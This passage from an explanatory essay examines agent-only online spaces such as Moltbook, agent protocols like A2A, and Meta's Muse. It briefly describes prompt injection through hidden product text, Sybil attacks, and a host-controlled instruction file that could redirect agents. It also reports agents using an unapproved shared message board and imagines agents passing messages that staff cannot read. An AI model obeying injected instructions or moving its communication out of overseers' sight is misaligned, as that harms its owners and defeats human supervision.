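# Online spaces for AI agents only: whether they are inevitable and how they could be designed

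## What an agent-only space is and how one works

An agent-only space is an online space whose rules let only AI agents post, vote or trade, whether or not people may watch. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as posting messages, buying things or running software. Most agents use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to work out each step. Unlike a chatbot, which typically answers a question and stops, an agent can read a web page, fill in a form and continue the task without a person typing in between.

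Each agent has an owner, the person or organisation that sets it up and on whose behalf it acts. The host is the company, group or person that runs the space and sets its rules. A mixed space is one where both people and agents take part as members. It is unclear whether agent-only spaces will spread whatever anyone decides, and how far hosts, owners and regulators can still shape them.

The definition depends on a space's rules, so a space can be agent-only even if people are behind some of its posts. Moltbook, the best-known example, is a Reddit-like forum where only agents may post, comment and vote, but a person can still tell an agent what to write. A smaller forum, 1F916, has no such rule. On its front page, quoted by the writer Howard Rheingold (2026), the host welcomes agents as citizens, asks for no login and tells human readers that "nothing at the door stops you from posting by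 hand". Strictly speaking, 1F916 is a mixed space, although its host designed it with agents in mind.

Two kinds of attack are common in agent-only spaces. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent takes it for an instruction. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) gives the example of a product description with a hidden line ordering any shopping agent to buy the product. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many accounts in order to look like many parties. Moltbook was very vulnerable to this at first. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that only about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed.

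### One agent's path through Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Most of its members run on OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released two months earlier. The owner installs OpenClaw on a computer, connects it to a language model and talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. New abilities come in packages called skills. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a skill as a zip file of written instructions, sometimes with extra scripts.

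To sign an agent up for Moltbook, its owner sends it a single message with a link to Moltbook's skill file and a request to follow the instructions there. The agent downloads the file, which lists the commands for everything a member can do. It then registers by sending a name and a short description to Moltbook's programming interface (API), a set of web addresses through which other programs can send requests to the site. Moltbook returns a short verification code, a link for the owner, and a secret key that the agent must attach to every later request.

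The owner must then confirm the account. ClawHub, a public library of OpenClaw skills, has copies of the file from different times. Under the early version, ClawHub's *Moltbook*, the owner opened the link and published a post on X, which tied the agent to an account there. The later version, ClawHub's *moltbook*, also requires the owner to verify an email address first. With that address, the owner can log in to a dashboard, see what the agent has been doing and replace a lost key. Under both versions, each X account is supposed to have only one agent, although Li reports that the early site let one person control hundreds.

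An agent acts only when something triggers it. In a messaging app, the trigger is usually a message from the owner. On Moltbook it is usually a timer, which OpenClaw's developers call the heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the timer goes off every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for owners who connect to Anthropic's models through certain kinds of login. Each time, the program sends the model a standing prompt telling it to read the checklist file if there is one, follow it strictly, and reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. Owners can change the interval, limit the timer to certain hours or switch it off. These settings affect how much owners pay, because each heartbeat is a full run of the model. With the whole conversation history attached, a run can use about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments by which model providers measure use), compared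 with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session.

Moltbook gets regular visits by having the agent add an entry to that checklist. At launch, the entry scheduled a visit every four hours or more, so an agent on the default timer woke about eight times per visit. The later version schedules a visit every 30 minutes, so the agent visits Moltbook nearly every time it wakes.

The entry is a very short instruction to fetch a second file from Moltbook's server and follow whatever is in it. The schedule is therefore stored on the owner's machine, but the instructions for each visit are on the host's server, where the host can change them at any time. Willison pointed out in launch week that a dishonest host, or an intruder who had broken into the site, could give every agent new orders at its next visit. ClawHub's security scan of the early version rates the same arrangement as high-risk. It also lets the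 host of an agent forum write its members' daily routine, which the host of a human forum such as Reddit cannot do.

Under the later version, an agent begins a visit by requesting a summary page. The page shows the number of new replies to the agent's posts, any private messages, recent posts from the accounts it follows and suggested next steps. The agent can then fetch a feed, open a discussion, comment, reply to a comment, and vote posts up or down. It can also start a discussion in one of the topic communities, which Moltbook calls submolts, or create a new community and appoint moderators. The instructions rank these activities, with answering replies near the top and new posts left for "when inspired".

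Most agents must also solve a small arithmetic puzzle in garbled text before a post becomes visible, to check that a language model is at work. Li found no limit in the site's first days that would have stopped one operator from posting thousands of times a minute. The later instructions allow one post every half hour, one comment every 20 seconds and 50 comments a day, with tighter limits during an agent's first 24 hours. When an agent finishes, it records the time of the visit and goes idle until the timer next goes off.

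Agents use Moltbook only through its programming interface, and the visual site exists for people to watch, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone where AI agents discuss cybersecurity*. A human visitor sees a familiar-looking forum with threads and vote counts, but no button for posting.

On 10 March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the forum's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs and that Meta did not disclose the price.

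Meta's stated reasons for buying Moltbook were mostly about identifying and connecting agents, not the conversations on the site. Vishal Shah of Meta praised a "registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*. In The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026), a spokesperson singled out the "always-on directory" through which agents connect. Such a directory would be as useful to agents that buy and sell as to agents that chat. Meta promised existing users only that they could stay temporarily, but the forum was still running in late 2026.

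### Forums, marketplaces and work channels

A forum like Moltbook is the easiest kind of agent-only space for the public to watch. Anyone can read the posts and comments, and researchers can collect them in bulk. But outsiders cannot see the private messages that established members can send each other, or the instructions that owners have given their agents.

In a marketplace, agents buy and sell on their owners' behalf. Lee and colleagues illustrate the appeal with online shopping, where a buyer has to read descriptions and reviews, weigh delivery times and return options, and compare prices across sellers. An agent can do this work, but shopping sites are not built for agents, and the hidden instruction in a product description shows how an agent can go wrong on one. Lee and colleagues expect businesses to emerge that offer platforms with safeguards for agents. The agent markets they review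 are experiments, often with just two agents and a fixed way of exchanging offers. The researchers running such an experiment can inspect all of it, whereas outsiders to a live market would probably see only what the host chose to publish, such as prices or completed sales.

Work channels are message channels that let agents on the same project pass each other tasks, files and results. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Best Of Moltbook* suggests that the natural way to do this is something like a private Slack, the messaging program that many offices use. The public cannot watch such a channel, but the organisation that runs it can, provided that the agents write in words.

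That condition is important in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the same post discusses. One of the main differences between its better and worse endings is how a company's own agents communicate. If they write messages in something like Slack, staff can follow the exchanges and step in early when an agent starts to misbehave. But if they pass each other packages of numbers from inside their models, staff cannot tell what is going on, even with full access to the channel.

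### Forerunners

People built online spaces for bots well before Moltbook. On SubredditSimulator, a section of Reddit, only bots posted, each imitating how Reddit's users write. Astral Codex Ten treats it as early proof that programs that learn from Reddit can reproduce its style. It considers Moltbook an advance in one respect, because the agents there are in some sense "playing themselves" and have their own errands and owners to write about.

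In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters run by a language model, and found that they behaved in socially believable ways. Li describes Moltbook as that experiment at roughly a thousand times the scale and without experimental controls. Chirper, a social network of accounts run by language models, came between the two, and Yiming Zhu and colleagues published a study of it in 2025.

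SubredditSimulator and Smallville each had one operator that controlled every member. Moltbook's agents belong to thousands of separate owners, many of whom also give the same agent access to their email and files. This makes a prompt injection more dangerous on Moltbook, where it can reach an owner's inbox, than in Smallville, where it could have spoiled an experiment.

### When agents make up a society

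Press coverage of Moltbook often treated it as a society of machines. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues listed four properties that a population of agents would need to count as one: individual objectives, rules, autonomy, and scale. For each property, they named a system that lacks it.

To have individual objectives, each agent must pursue its own interests, or its user's, even when they conflict with the aims of other agents or of the system as a whole. The agents can all have the same kind of objective, as in a market where every trader wants to maximise their own profit. A software team in which one agent plans, another writes the code and a third reviews it does not meet this requirement, because the agents serve only a common goal. By this standard, most work channels are not societies, however many agents they contain.

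A space's rules cover what members may do, what they can see, how disputes are settled and what happens after a violation. Agents on the open internet that deal with each other through improvised channels may interact constantly, but on one view nothing binds them together.

Autonomy means that the agents make most of the decisions themselves, although a user may set the overall goal. Automated trading on financial exchanges lacks this autonomy. The trading programs pursue competing objectives under strict rules and at enormous scale, but they carry out strategies that people wrote in advance. Lee and colleagues call this a society of trading firms.

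The last property, which the paper calls scale and complexity, requires a large population whose members keep interacting over time, so that patterns appear that nobody could predict from a single agent. Two or three agents negotiating a price are too few. Commercial chatbots serve billions of people but do not meet this requirement, because they form no lasting relationships with one another. The paper does not specify how large a population must be, and it allows that a valid society may need further properties.

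Measured against this list, Smallville had autonomous characters, but there were only 25 of them and they shared cooperative goals. Moltbook clearly has the scale, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) draws on about 185,000 of its active agents. Moltbook also has written rules, with posting limits, moderators and automatic removal of cryptocurrency posts from communities that have not opted in, though Lee and colleagues do not grade it on that property.

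Their doubts concern autonomy and individual objectives. Outsiders can see only posts, comments and votes, so they cannot tell whether an agent acted on its own or because its owner had just told it to. The early instruction file invites owners to prompt their agents whenever they like, for instance to post about the day's work or upvote posts on some topic. Astral Codex Ten supposes that owners' prompts range from "post about whatever you want" to a finished text for the agent to copy. Objectives are also hard to judge because outsiders cannot see the prompts and incentives that shape what an agent does.

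Lee and colleagues therefore conclude that Moltbook offers limited evidence of the two properties, but they do not conclude that the properties are absent. They think no system yet meets the full standard.

OpenClaw's timer partly gets around the problem. An agent that posts only when the timer wakes it should leave fairly even gaps between its posts, while an owner who steps in will tend to break the rhythm. Li uses this difference to estimate which agents were acting without direct prompting. Li acknowledges that the method can miss an owner's influence, because an agent with standing orders to post advertisements will also post at regular intervals.

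## What is pushing agents to deal with each other

Agents visit Moltbook because a timer and an instruction file send them there. The reason is more practical in shopping and office work, where letting agents deal with each other may save their owners time and money. People are also setting up millions of personal agents, technology companies have agreed on shared ways for agents to exchange messages, and Meta expects to earn money from a network of its own agents. High computing costs, security problems and wary businesses are slowing all of this.

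### Personal agents in many hands

Agents can deal with each other only if both sides of a deal have one. On the consumer side, the clearest sign of growth is Muse, a personal agent from Meta that can browse the web, send emails and book travel. Meta released it in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people there had set one up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. In the first week, Meta had to work with the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits.

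It is less clear how many of those people use Muse regularly. Osmonbekov reports that a quarter of them use it every day, which would be at least 2.5 million people. But Yildirim (2026), in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*, quotes Zuckerberg as saying that more than a quarter of users shop with it, not that they use it every day.

An agent that shops is also not necessarily dealing with another agent. *The Agentic Economy*, a 2025 paper by Rothschild, Mobius and other Microsoft researchers, distinguishes assistant agents, which act for consumers, from service agents, which act for businesses. It notes that many assistant agents point and click on ordinary websites as a person would. Such an agent can ask only for what the site's forms allow. A caterer, for example, may be willing to change almost anything on a menu but offer only a basic contact form online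 and leave special requests to its staff. A service agent could settle the details directly with the customer's agent. In 2025, however, most service agents, such as Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, talked only to people.

Businesses also have a reason to change how agents reach them. The website of the Personal Agent Protocol, a proposed standard for contact between personal agents and companies, describes the present choice as all or nothing: a company can block a customer's agent, or the agent can sign in as the customer and do anything the customer could. Companies then work to detect agents, and agents try to avoid detection. As more customers send agents, both sides have to put in more effort, and an official way for agents to connect becomes more attractive.

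### Cheaper search and bargaining

The economic case rests on transaction costs, which are the costs of using a market on top of the price. They include finding out prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that agents could eventually do all of this very cheaply. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs help explain why firms exist. A company may employ its own designer, for example, because finding and hiring a new one for every job would be too much trouble. If agents remove most of that trouble, the company can buy more from outside, and each purchase is another chance for two agents to deal with each other.

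Agents make searching easier because they can ask many sellers for quotes at once. In models of bargaining, economists usually assume that negotiators want to finish quickly because human time is scarce. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can start earlier, negotiate with many parties at once and continue for longer. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. Agents could also do errands that people now skip because the effort outweighs the gain.

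Rothschild and colleagues emphasise the effort of starting a new business relationship. A person may stay with a mediocre tax preparer to avoid explaining their finances again. An assistant agent that already has the details could pass them to a new preparer's agent, which would make switching easy.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be adopted first in markets where people already use human agents or matching platforms, such as job search, property and freelance work. They also expect adoption to depend on how easily owners can describe what they want. A home seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things. Small errors in describing these preferences can lead an agent to the wrong house.

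This argument leads fairly directly to agent-only spaces. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agent-only storefronts may multiply, because a shop designed for agents can work faster and adapt its information to each visitor. They add that consumers would find transactions at these storefronts harder to inspect.

So far the argument is mostly theory. Shahidi and colleagues cite one study in which job seekers did better when interviewed by AI than by a human employer, and another in which software help with application essays raised hiring. Both had a person on at least one side, so they are weak evidence about what happens when two agents bargain. Many economists also expected the internet to wipe out price differences between sellers by making search easier, but it largely didn't. Sellers may respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare.

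Agents can also clog a market by making communication easy. If an agent can write a tailored application in seconds, employers may receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. Shahidi and colleagues treat this as a drawback of wide adoption, but it could also speed up adoption, since an employer with thousands of machine-written applications has a good reason to let an agent read them.

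### How two agents exchange work

Agents from different makers need a common way to find each other and exchange messages. Without one, programmers have to write separate code for every pair of systems. Twenty companies that all wanted to connect would need 190 such links. With a shared protocol, each company would set up only its own side.

The most prominent protocol for communication between agents is Agent2Agent, or A2A. Google announced it in April 2025 and two months later handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) explains the steps of an exchange and how advertising companies could use the protocol. For example, an advertising agency's agent could use it to buy space from a publisher's agent.

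The agency's agent begins by fetching the publisher's agent card, a file that describes the publisher's agent. The card is normally at a standard address on the publisher's website, though the agency can also get it from a private directory or enter the details in advance. It lists the agent's name and provider, the addresses where it receives messages, the ways of signing in that it accepts, and its skills, which might include answering a proposed deal.

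The agency's agent then signs in and sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The publisher's agent can reply at once or open a task, a piece of work with its own ID. The task has a status that the agency's agent can check, such as "working". If the publisher's agent needs a budget or a password, it pauses the task until the agency's agent sends one. The agents can also use the pause to negotiate or get a person's approval. The task ends when the publisher's agent completes it, rejects it or fails to finish it, or when either side cancels it. A completed task returns a result, such as a document or an image. The agency's agent can wait for the result, check back later or ask for updates.

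The agency's agent sees only what the publisher's agent sends back, not its reasoning, memory or tools. This lets companies do business without exposing their internal systems, but the agency cannot check how the publisher's agent arrived at its offer.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by Anthropic, instead connects an agent to tools and data sources. In the advertising example, the publisher's agent could use MCP to look up unsold space in the publisher's own database, and A2A to discuss a price with the agency's agent. Unlike a database, which returns what the publisher's agent requests, the agency's agent can ask questions, propose something else or refuse.

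In practice, MCP and A2A overlap. Rijo notes that the model agents from IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, mainly use MCP and use A2A for conversational queries. Counting A2A users would therefore miss some dealings between agents.

A2A has gained support quickly. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organisations grew from more than 50 to more than 150 in the protocol's first year. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud services. IBM merged its own rival protocol into A2A in August 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, interprets the merger as a sign that the field is settling on one standard. It took over A2A in August 2026 and had 305 members by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

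These numbers are good evidence that suppliers agree on a standard, but not of how much agents use it. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) put the number of backers at over 150 in August, the same figure as in April. The project also reports live use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but not how many tasks agents complete there.

Some of that use is inside a single company. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes, for instance, how the cloud data company Eon adopted A2A when it had to separate three specialist agents from the rest of its in-house assistant. Such a system is a work channel whose agents all have the same owner.

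Meta is developing the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how consumers' agents deal with companies, with Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and the customer-service company Sierra, among others, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). The protocol's website gives the example of a customer who wants to return a jacket. The customer's agent reads a file on the shop's website to find the shop's agent, then asks it about returning the jacket. When the shop's agent needs to see the order, the customer signs in on the shop's page and decides whether the personal agent may only view the account or also make changes.

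Under this protocol, a person can also join the conversation, and each side must state whether a person or an AI is speaking. A shop that uses the protocol this way is running a mixed space, so companies can encourage agents to deal with each other without excluding people.

### Network effects and who owns the network

A network effect occurs when each new member makes a network more useful to the others. A restaurant has much more reason to set up a booking agent when a million local customers have agents than when a hundred do, and each restaurant that does so gives customers another reason to get their own. The network's value grows more slowly than the number of possible pairs, which rises from 45 with ten agents to 4,950 with a hundred, because most pairs will never have any business with each other.

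Zuckerberg is relying on this effect. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he set out the aim of an always-on agent for billions of people. On the October call he said that billions of Muse agents working together could do more for people and businesses than separate ones. He wants to build "a large-scale Muse network as quickly as possible". Yildirim reports that this is one reason Meta does not charge everyone for Muse from the start, and adds that it is unclear what the agents would do together. Even a billion Muse users would be about a hundred times as many as Meta had in October. The early figures show that people want an agent that runs errands, but they give little evidence of whether a network of such agents would be more useful.

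Meta also has a direct financial motive. It plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, while consumers pay only if they want heavier use or more advanced models. Each additional shopper or shop would then bring Meta more sales to charge for. Meta already earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn even more per user. That forecast explains why Meta would pay for a free service now, although its advertising business, with revenue of $63.1 billion in the third quarter, is still far better established. Osmonbekov observes that customers who delegate their shopping to Muse would give Meta more influence over which sellers they find.

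Whether one company can profit in this way depends on who controls the connections. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish unscripted communication, in which agents can discuss anything in ordinary language, from unrestricted communication, in which any agent may contact any other. Better models and protocols can make communication unscripted, but market power and regulation determine whether it is unrestricted.

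Rothschild and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In what they call an agentic walled garden, a few large companies supply the assistant agents and decide which service agents these can reach, much as app stores decide which apps people can install. These companies can keep out fraudulent agents, insure users against mistakes and help them find good agents. They can also charge high fees and shut out competitors. In an open "web of agents", any agent can join and trade with any other, as with websites today. Competition would be stronger, but companies and governments would have to agree on standards and find shared ways to establish trust.

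The same division affects which agent a consumer uses. Shahidi and colleagues contrast an agent that the user brings with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends to visitors. The user's own agent can compare several shops, but a platform may slow it down or block it. The platform's agent works smoothly and needs little setup, but it may steer the user towards whatever benefits the platform.

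An open protocol does not guarantee an open network. Anyone can implement the Personal Agent Protocol, but each company that does so decides which personal agents to admit. Meta could support the protocol and still keep the most useful features of the Muse network for its own agents. The service agents that Meta launched for businesses in March 2025 are a precedent, since only users of its own platforms could reach them. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), a later paper with the same title as Rothschild and colleagues' work, warns of "concentrated protocol rent", meaning income that goes to whoever controls the rules of exchange. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes the shape of such an economy as a design choice.

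### What slows the growth

The most obvious constraint is the cost of computing. Zuckerberg admitted on the October call that Muse is "very compute intensive to run". Meta expects to invest between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, compared with $72.2 billion the year before, and in the third quarter it spent $2.1 billion more cash than it brought in. These sums cover far more than Muse, so they are not a measure of what one agent costs.

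Zuckerberg plans to make Muse use computing ten times as efficiently within a year, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). That would not offset the growth he wants. If Muse grew from 10 million users to a billion and use per person stayed the same, Meta's computing bill would still be ten times today's.

Computing costs also weaken the economic argument for endless bargaining. An agent does not get tired, but somebody has to pay for the computing power used in each extra round of negotiation. Letting an agent haggle for days makes sense for a house, but probably not for a pair of socks. Shahidi and colleagues expect that if more computing produces better results, the price of an agent's services could rise with the value of the deal.

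Many businesses are reluctant for other reasons. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told analysts that adoption "will likely be uneven" because some companies want to keep their direct relationship with customers. She expects more to join once agents have shown that they can operate safely. But Yildirim reports that Muse gave one user's home address to a stranger, that Meta had to fix a flaw that could let hackers take over an account, and that Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site.

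The protocols also have gaps. Eon found that A2A did not pass on who had asked a question, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer. The company says it would choose A2A again, but both gaps would be more serious between strangers than between colleagues. A2A also has no standard directory where agents can look each other up. The Linux Foundation has taken on a separate project, the Agent Name Service, to help with discovery and identity.

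Another gap is payment, since A2A and MCP carry messages but have no payment system of their own. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) argues that open networks of agents are unlikely to grow large unless the people who maintain them can earn money. It compares them with the Semantic Web, an effort in the 2000s to make the web readable by machines, which it says failed because there was no income from maintaining the shared vocabularies it needed.

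Companies are now adding payments through separate protocols. Stripe and OpenAI announced one in September 2025, and more than 60 organisations support another, the Agent Payments Protocol, which works alongside A2A. The lack of a way to pay is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2025, at least for purchases. It is less clear who will pay for shared directories and other services that no single company needs to provide.

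### How to measure the growth

Growth figures for agents can count different things. Registered agents are accounts that someone has created, verified agents are accounts tied to a confirmed owner, and active agents are accounts that post or comment in a given period. These numbers differ widely on Moltbook.

On 6 June 2026, Moltbook claimed to have 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 (7.1%) were verified, meaning that someone had confirmed the agent as theirs.

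The registered total had almost doubled since early February, when Moltbook claimed 1.5 million. This may overstate growth, because an owner can create many accounts, and an agent that posts once and never returns can still be counted. The verified count is harder to inflate, but it doesn't measure use, because an owner may confirm an agent in February and switch it off in March.

The number of active agents is a better guide, provided the period it covers is given. The roughly 185,000 active agents in Garcia's study equal 6.4% of the registered total in June and are close to the number of verified agents. The comparison is rough because Garcia counted agents active over a period, while Moltbook's figures are totals on a single day. The groups may also differ, since an active agent is not necessarily verified.

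Measuring growth requires counting active agents over two periods of equal length. Suppose 150,000 agents posted in March and 100,000 in September, while the registered total rose from two million to three million. The forum would have lost a third of its active members even though its registered total had grown by half. Public figures for Moltbook's activity in the second half of 2026 are scarce. Moltbook's survival is weak evidence of activity, because a forum can stay online long after most of its members have stopped posting.

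The same caution applies outside Moltbook. The figure of 10 million Muse agents is most like a count of registrations, because it includes everyone who has set one up. A2A has 150 supporting organisations, but some may hardly use it. Neither figure includes the number of tasks and sales that agents with different owners complete together each month, which would be a more direct measure of how much agents deal with each other.

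## Whether growth makes agent-only spaces inevitable

People who call agent-only spaces inevitable often treat three different claims as one. The first is that agents will deal with each other often, the second is that they will do so in spaces of their own, and the third and strongest is that people will be shut out of those spaces or unable to follow what happens there. The first does not imply the others, because agents could deal with each other constantly in places that people share and can easily inspect.

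Evidence that agents often interact with each other does not show that they have a space of their own. They may deal with each other all day in a market where people also trade. Nor does evidence of a separate space show that people are kept from reading it, since anyone can read Moltbook, which is a space for agents.

### The case for inevitability

Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, made one of the broadest predictions four days after Moltbook opened. His *Into the mist* compares the forum to a demonstration flight by the Wright brothers because Moltbook combined large scale with messy real-world conditions. He expects large parts of the internet to feel the same way, with people arriving somewhere new to find a huge crowd of agents deep in conversation, using unfamiliar languages and trading in currencies better suited to agents than to people.

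Clark also argues that companies will lose the means to prevent this. A company can cut off an agent that runs on its proprietary model, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Once such models are good enough to run these agents, Clark writes, control through proprietary platforms "drops to zero", and the number of agents will depend on the available computing power. The change had already begun when Clark wrote. One Moltbook post in the essay describes how it feels to switch from Anthropic's Claude to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model.

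Competition makes it harder for any one company to hold back. *Nicht mehr suchen, sondern wollen* (Fehrensen, 2026) describes Meta, OpenAI and a few startups competing for the position between people and the web. The winner will be whoever learns what customers want before they start to search. Sellers face similar pressure. Suppose one travel firm has an employee approve every message its agent sends, while a rival has an employee approve only the final booking. If the rival can send a quote in a minute and the first firm needs a day, the first firm will probably have to change its practice or lose customers, even if neither firm wants to remove people from the conversation.

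The science writer Joelle Renstrom reaches a similar conclusion in WBUR's *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn’t*. Bots already fill Facebook, X and other platforms, so filtering out the humans "seems like an inevitable step", Renstrom writes.

Agents may make a space for themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had used a shared message board that nobody had approved.

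Together, these arguments make it very likely that some agent-only spaces will always exist. To prevent them, every company, hobbyist and government would have to refrain from opening one and stop agents from improvising their own. One person with a server is enough to defeat that effort. However, this gives little indication of how much agents will use these spaces or what people will be able to see.

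### Will agents deal with each other often?

Wheatley (2026) reported in June that web traffic from AI agents had surpassed that of humans. But traffic is a poor measure of how often agents deal with each other. An agent that compares 20 shops for one pair of shoes makes at least 20 visits and may not meet another agent on any of them.

A better reason to expect frequent dealings between agents is that companies are building the protocols for them and hope to profit. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, expect a growing share of internet traffic to be between software agents acting for different people or organisations. This is the safest of the three claims because it doesn't require agents to do anything they can't already do, though high computing costs or a series of security failures could delay the shift.

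Komaitis and Chowdhury want the internet to remain "human-directed" and do not conclude that people will lose their place in it. They ask for ways to check who authorised an agent, what it may do and for how long, and to withdraw that permission. The forecast of frequent dealings is compatible with close human supervision, whether or not companies adopt these measures.

### Will they do so in spaces of their own?

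The practical argument for separate spaces is that agents waste computing power on pages designed for people. Beyatte (2026), in *The Web Was Built for Us. The Machines Want Their Own*, reports that Pilot Protocol, an open-source networking layer that Artemii Amelin founded for agents, had 250,000 agents before its public launch. This is a sign of demand, though not necessarily of use.

Agents are also getting better at using the web that people use, which reduces the effort a separate space would save them. *La web agéntica ya está aquí* (Huckins, 2026), the Spanish edition of an MIT Technology Review article, describes an internet that is no longer only for humans. In a passage from the English version, which a reader reposted in *The Agentic Web Is Here* (Corky, 2026), Huckins concludes that agents can navigate the human web almost as readily as people can. Ethan Mollick, a professor at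 the Wharton School, says there that people expected to have to build a bridge to the agents, but the agents "just were able to cross the bridge already".

A company can also make its site easier for agents to use without keeping people out. An online shop, for example, can show people a web page and send agents the same prices and stock as plain data. Saving computing power is a good reason to offer agents this data, but a much weaker reason to build a shop that only agents can use.

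Moltbook was not created to meet an economic need either. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that he wanted his agent to do more than answer emails, and that he and the agent had coded a site where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind" (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). A space that starts as one person's idea can easily disappear when interest fades.

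Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in February that "Moltbook maybe (is a passing fad) but OpenClaw is not". He thought software that can write code and operate a computer would last. Altman sells such software, so his confidence in it is unsurprising, but he was right to separate the two, because agents can become part of everyday life even if a forum for them does not.

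Later evidence does not settle whether Moltbook was a fad. Garcia analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments, which is a lot of activity for a fad, but these totals do not show whether activity was rising or falling. Even if Moltbook lasted, the success of one forum would not show that agents will do most of their trading or office work in spaces without people.

### Will people be shut out or unable to follow?

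On Moltbook, a rule keeps people from joining conversations, though they can still follow them. A space can also admit everyone and still be impossible to keep up with. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 19 million comments in Garcia's data would need about 26 years of full-time work to read them.

People can, however, know what is going on without reading every comment. Garcia studied the whole collection with software, and a host can search it or check a random sample. Following the agents becomes much harder in the situation Clark worries about, where they write in a code or their messages make sense only to those who have read thousands of earlier ones.

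Clark thinks people could still do something about being left behind. The essay proposes translation agents that would enter these spaces on people's behalf and explain what is happening. The proposal is untested, and Clark admits that such an agent might be swayed by the conversations it was sent to report on. An owner who cannot read the original conversations would struggle to notice. Owners could partly check for this by comparing reports from several translators built on different models, though the translators could still share a mistake.

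Competition also gives less support to this claim than to the other two. In the travel example, the rival firm gained its advantage by not waiting for approval. It could still keep a readable record of every message and have staff check some of them the next day, without delaying any quotes. Such a record may even help a firm keep its customers' trust. Customers also limit how much they will let agents do. Mike Krieger of Anthropic said at the same event as Altman that most people were not ready to give AI full autonomy over their computers.

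Firms would have a stronger commercial motive to drop the record if agents could work much faster in a form that people cannot read, because insisting on ordinary language would slow their agents down. It is unclear how large the speed advantage would be, and it could differ greatly between, say, financial trading and holiday bookings.

Many observers doubt that even Moltbook is free of human involvement. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called the forum "AI theater". *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage from his article in which Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai says that people are involved at every step and that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". Greyling goes too far if he means that an owner orders each post, because an OpenClaw agent can visit the forum on a timer for weeks after a single instruction. However, a person gave that instruction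 and can withdraw it.

Renstrom agrees, despite calling the removal of people a seemingly inevitable step. The WBUR essay describes real autonomy as "both a myth and a marketing ploy" and says that humans control what happens on Moltbook while trying to look as though they don't. These statements can both be true if people stop posting from their own accounts but still decide what many of the agents say.

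The agents also depend on people to run the site, pay for the computing and leave them switched on. A few owners can be behind a very large number of accounts. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz told Huamani that he had his own agent register a million Moltbook users, at a time when the site claimed about 1.6 million. If all of those accounts were in the total, he was responsible for more than 60% of it.

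Open-weight models remove only some of this dependence. The model's developer can no longer switch the agent off, but the agent's owner can, and the space's host can still close its account. An owner who runs an open model on private hardware and also hosts the space escapes most outside control, but a person is still in charge of the agent.

The people who control a space are not necessarily the people it affects, though. Imagine that two large landlords let their agents discuss rents in a private channel. Both landlords can read every message, while their tenants can read none and may not know the channel exists. Humans still control this channel, but the tenants are shut out of it. This outcome is much more likely than one in which nobody can follow the agents, and it results from a decision by the landlords that a court or regulator could challenge.

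### Telescript, a forecast from the 1990s

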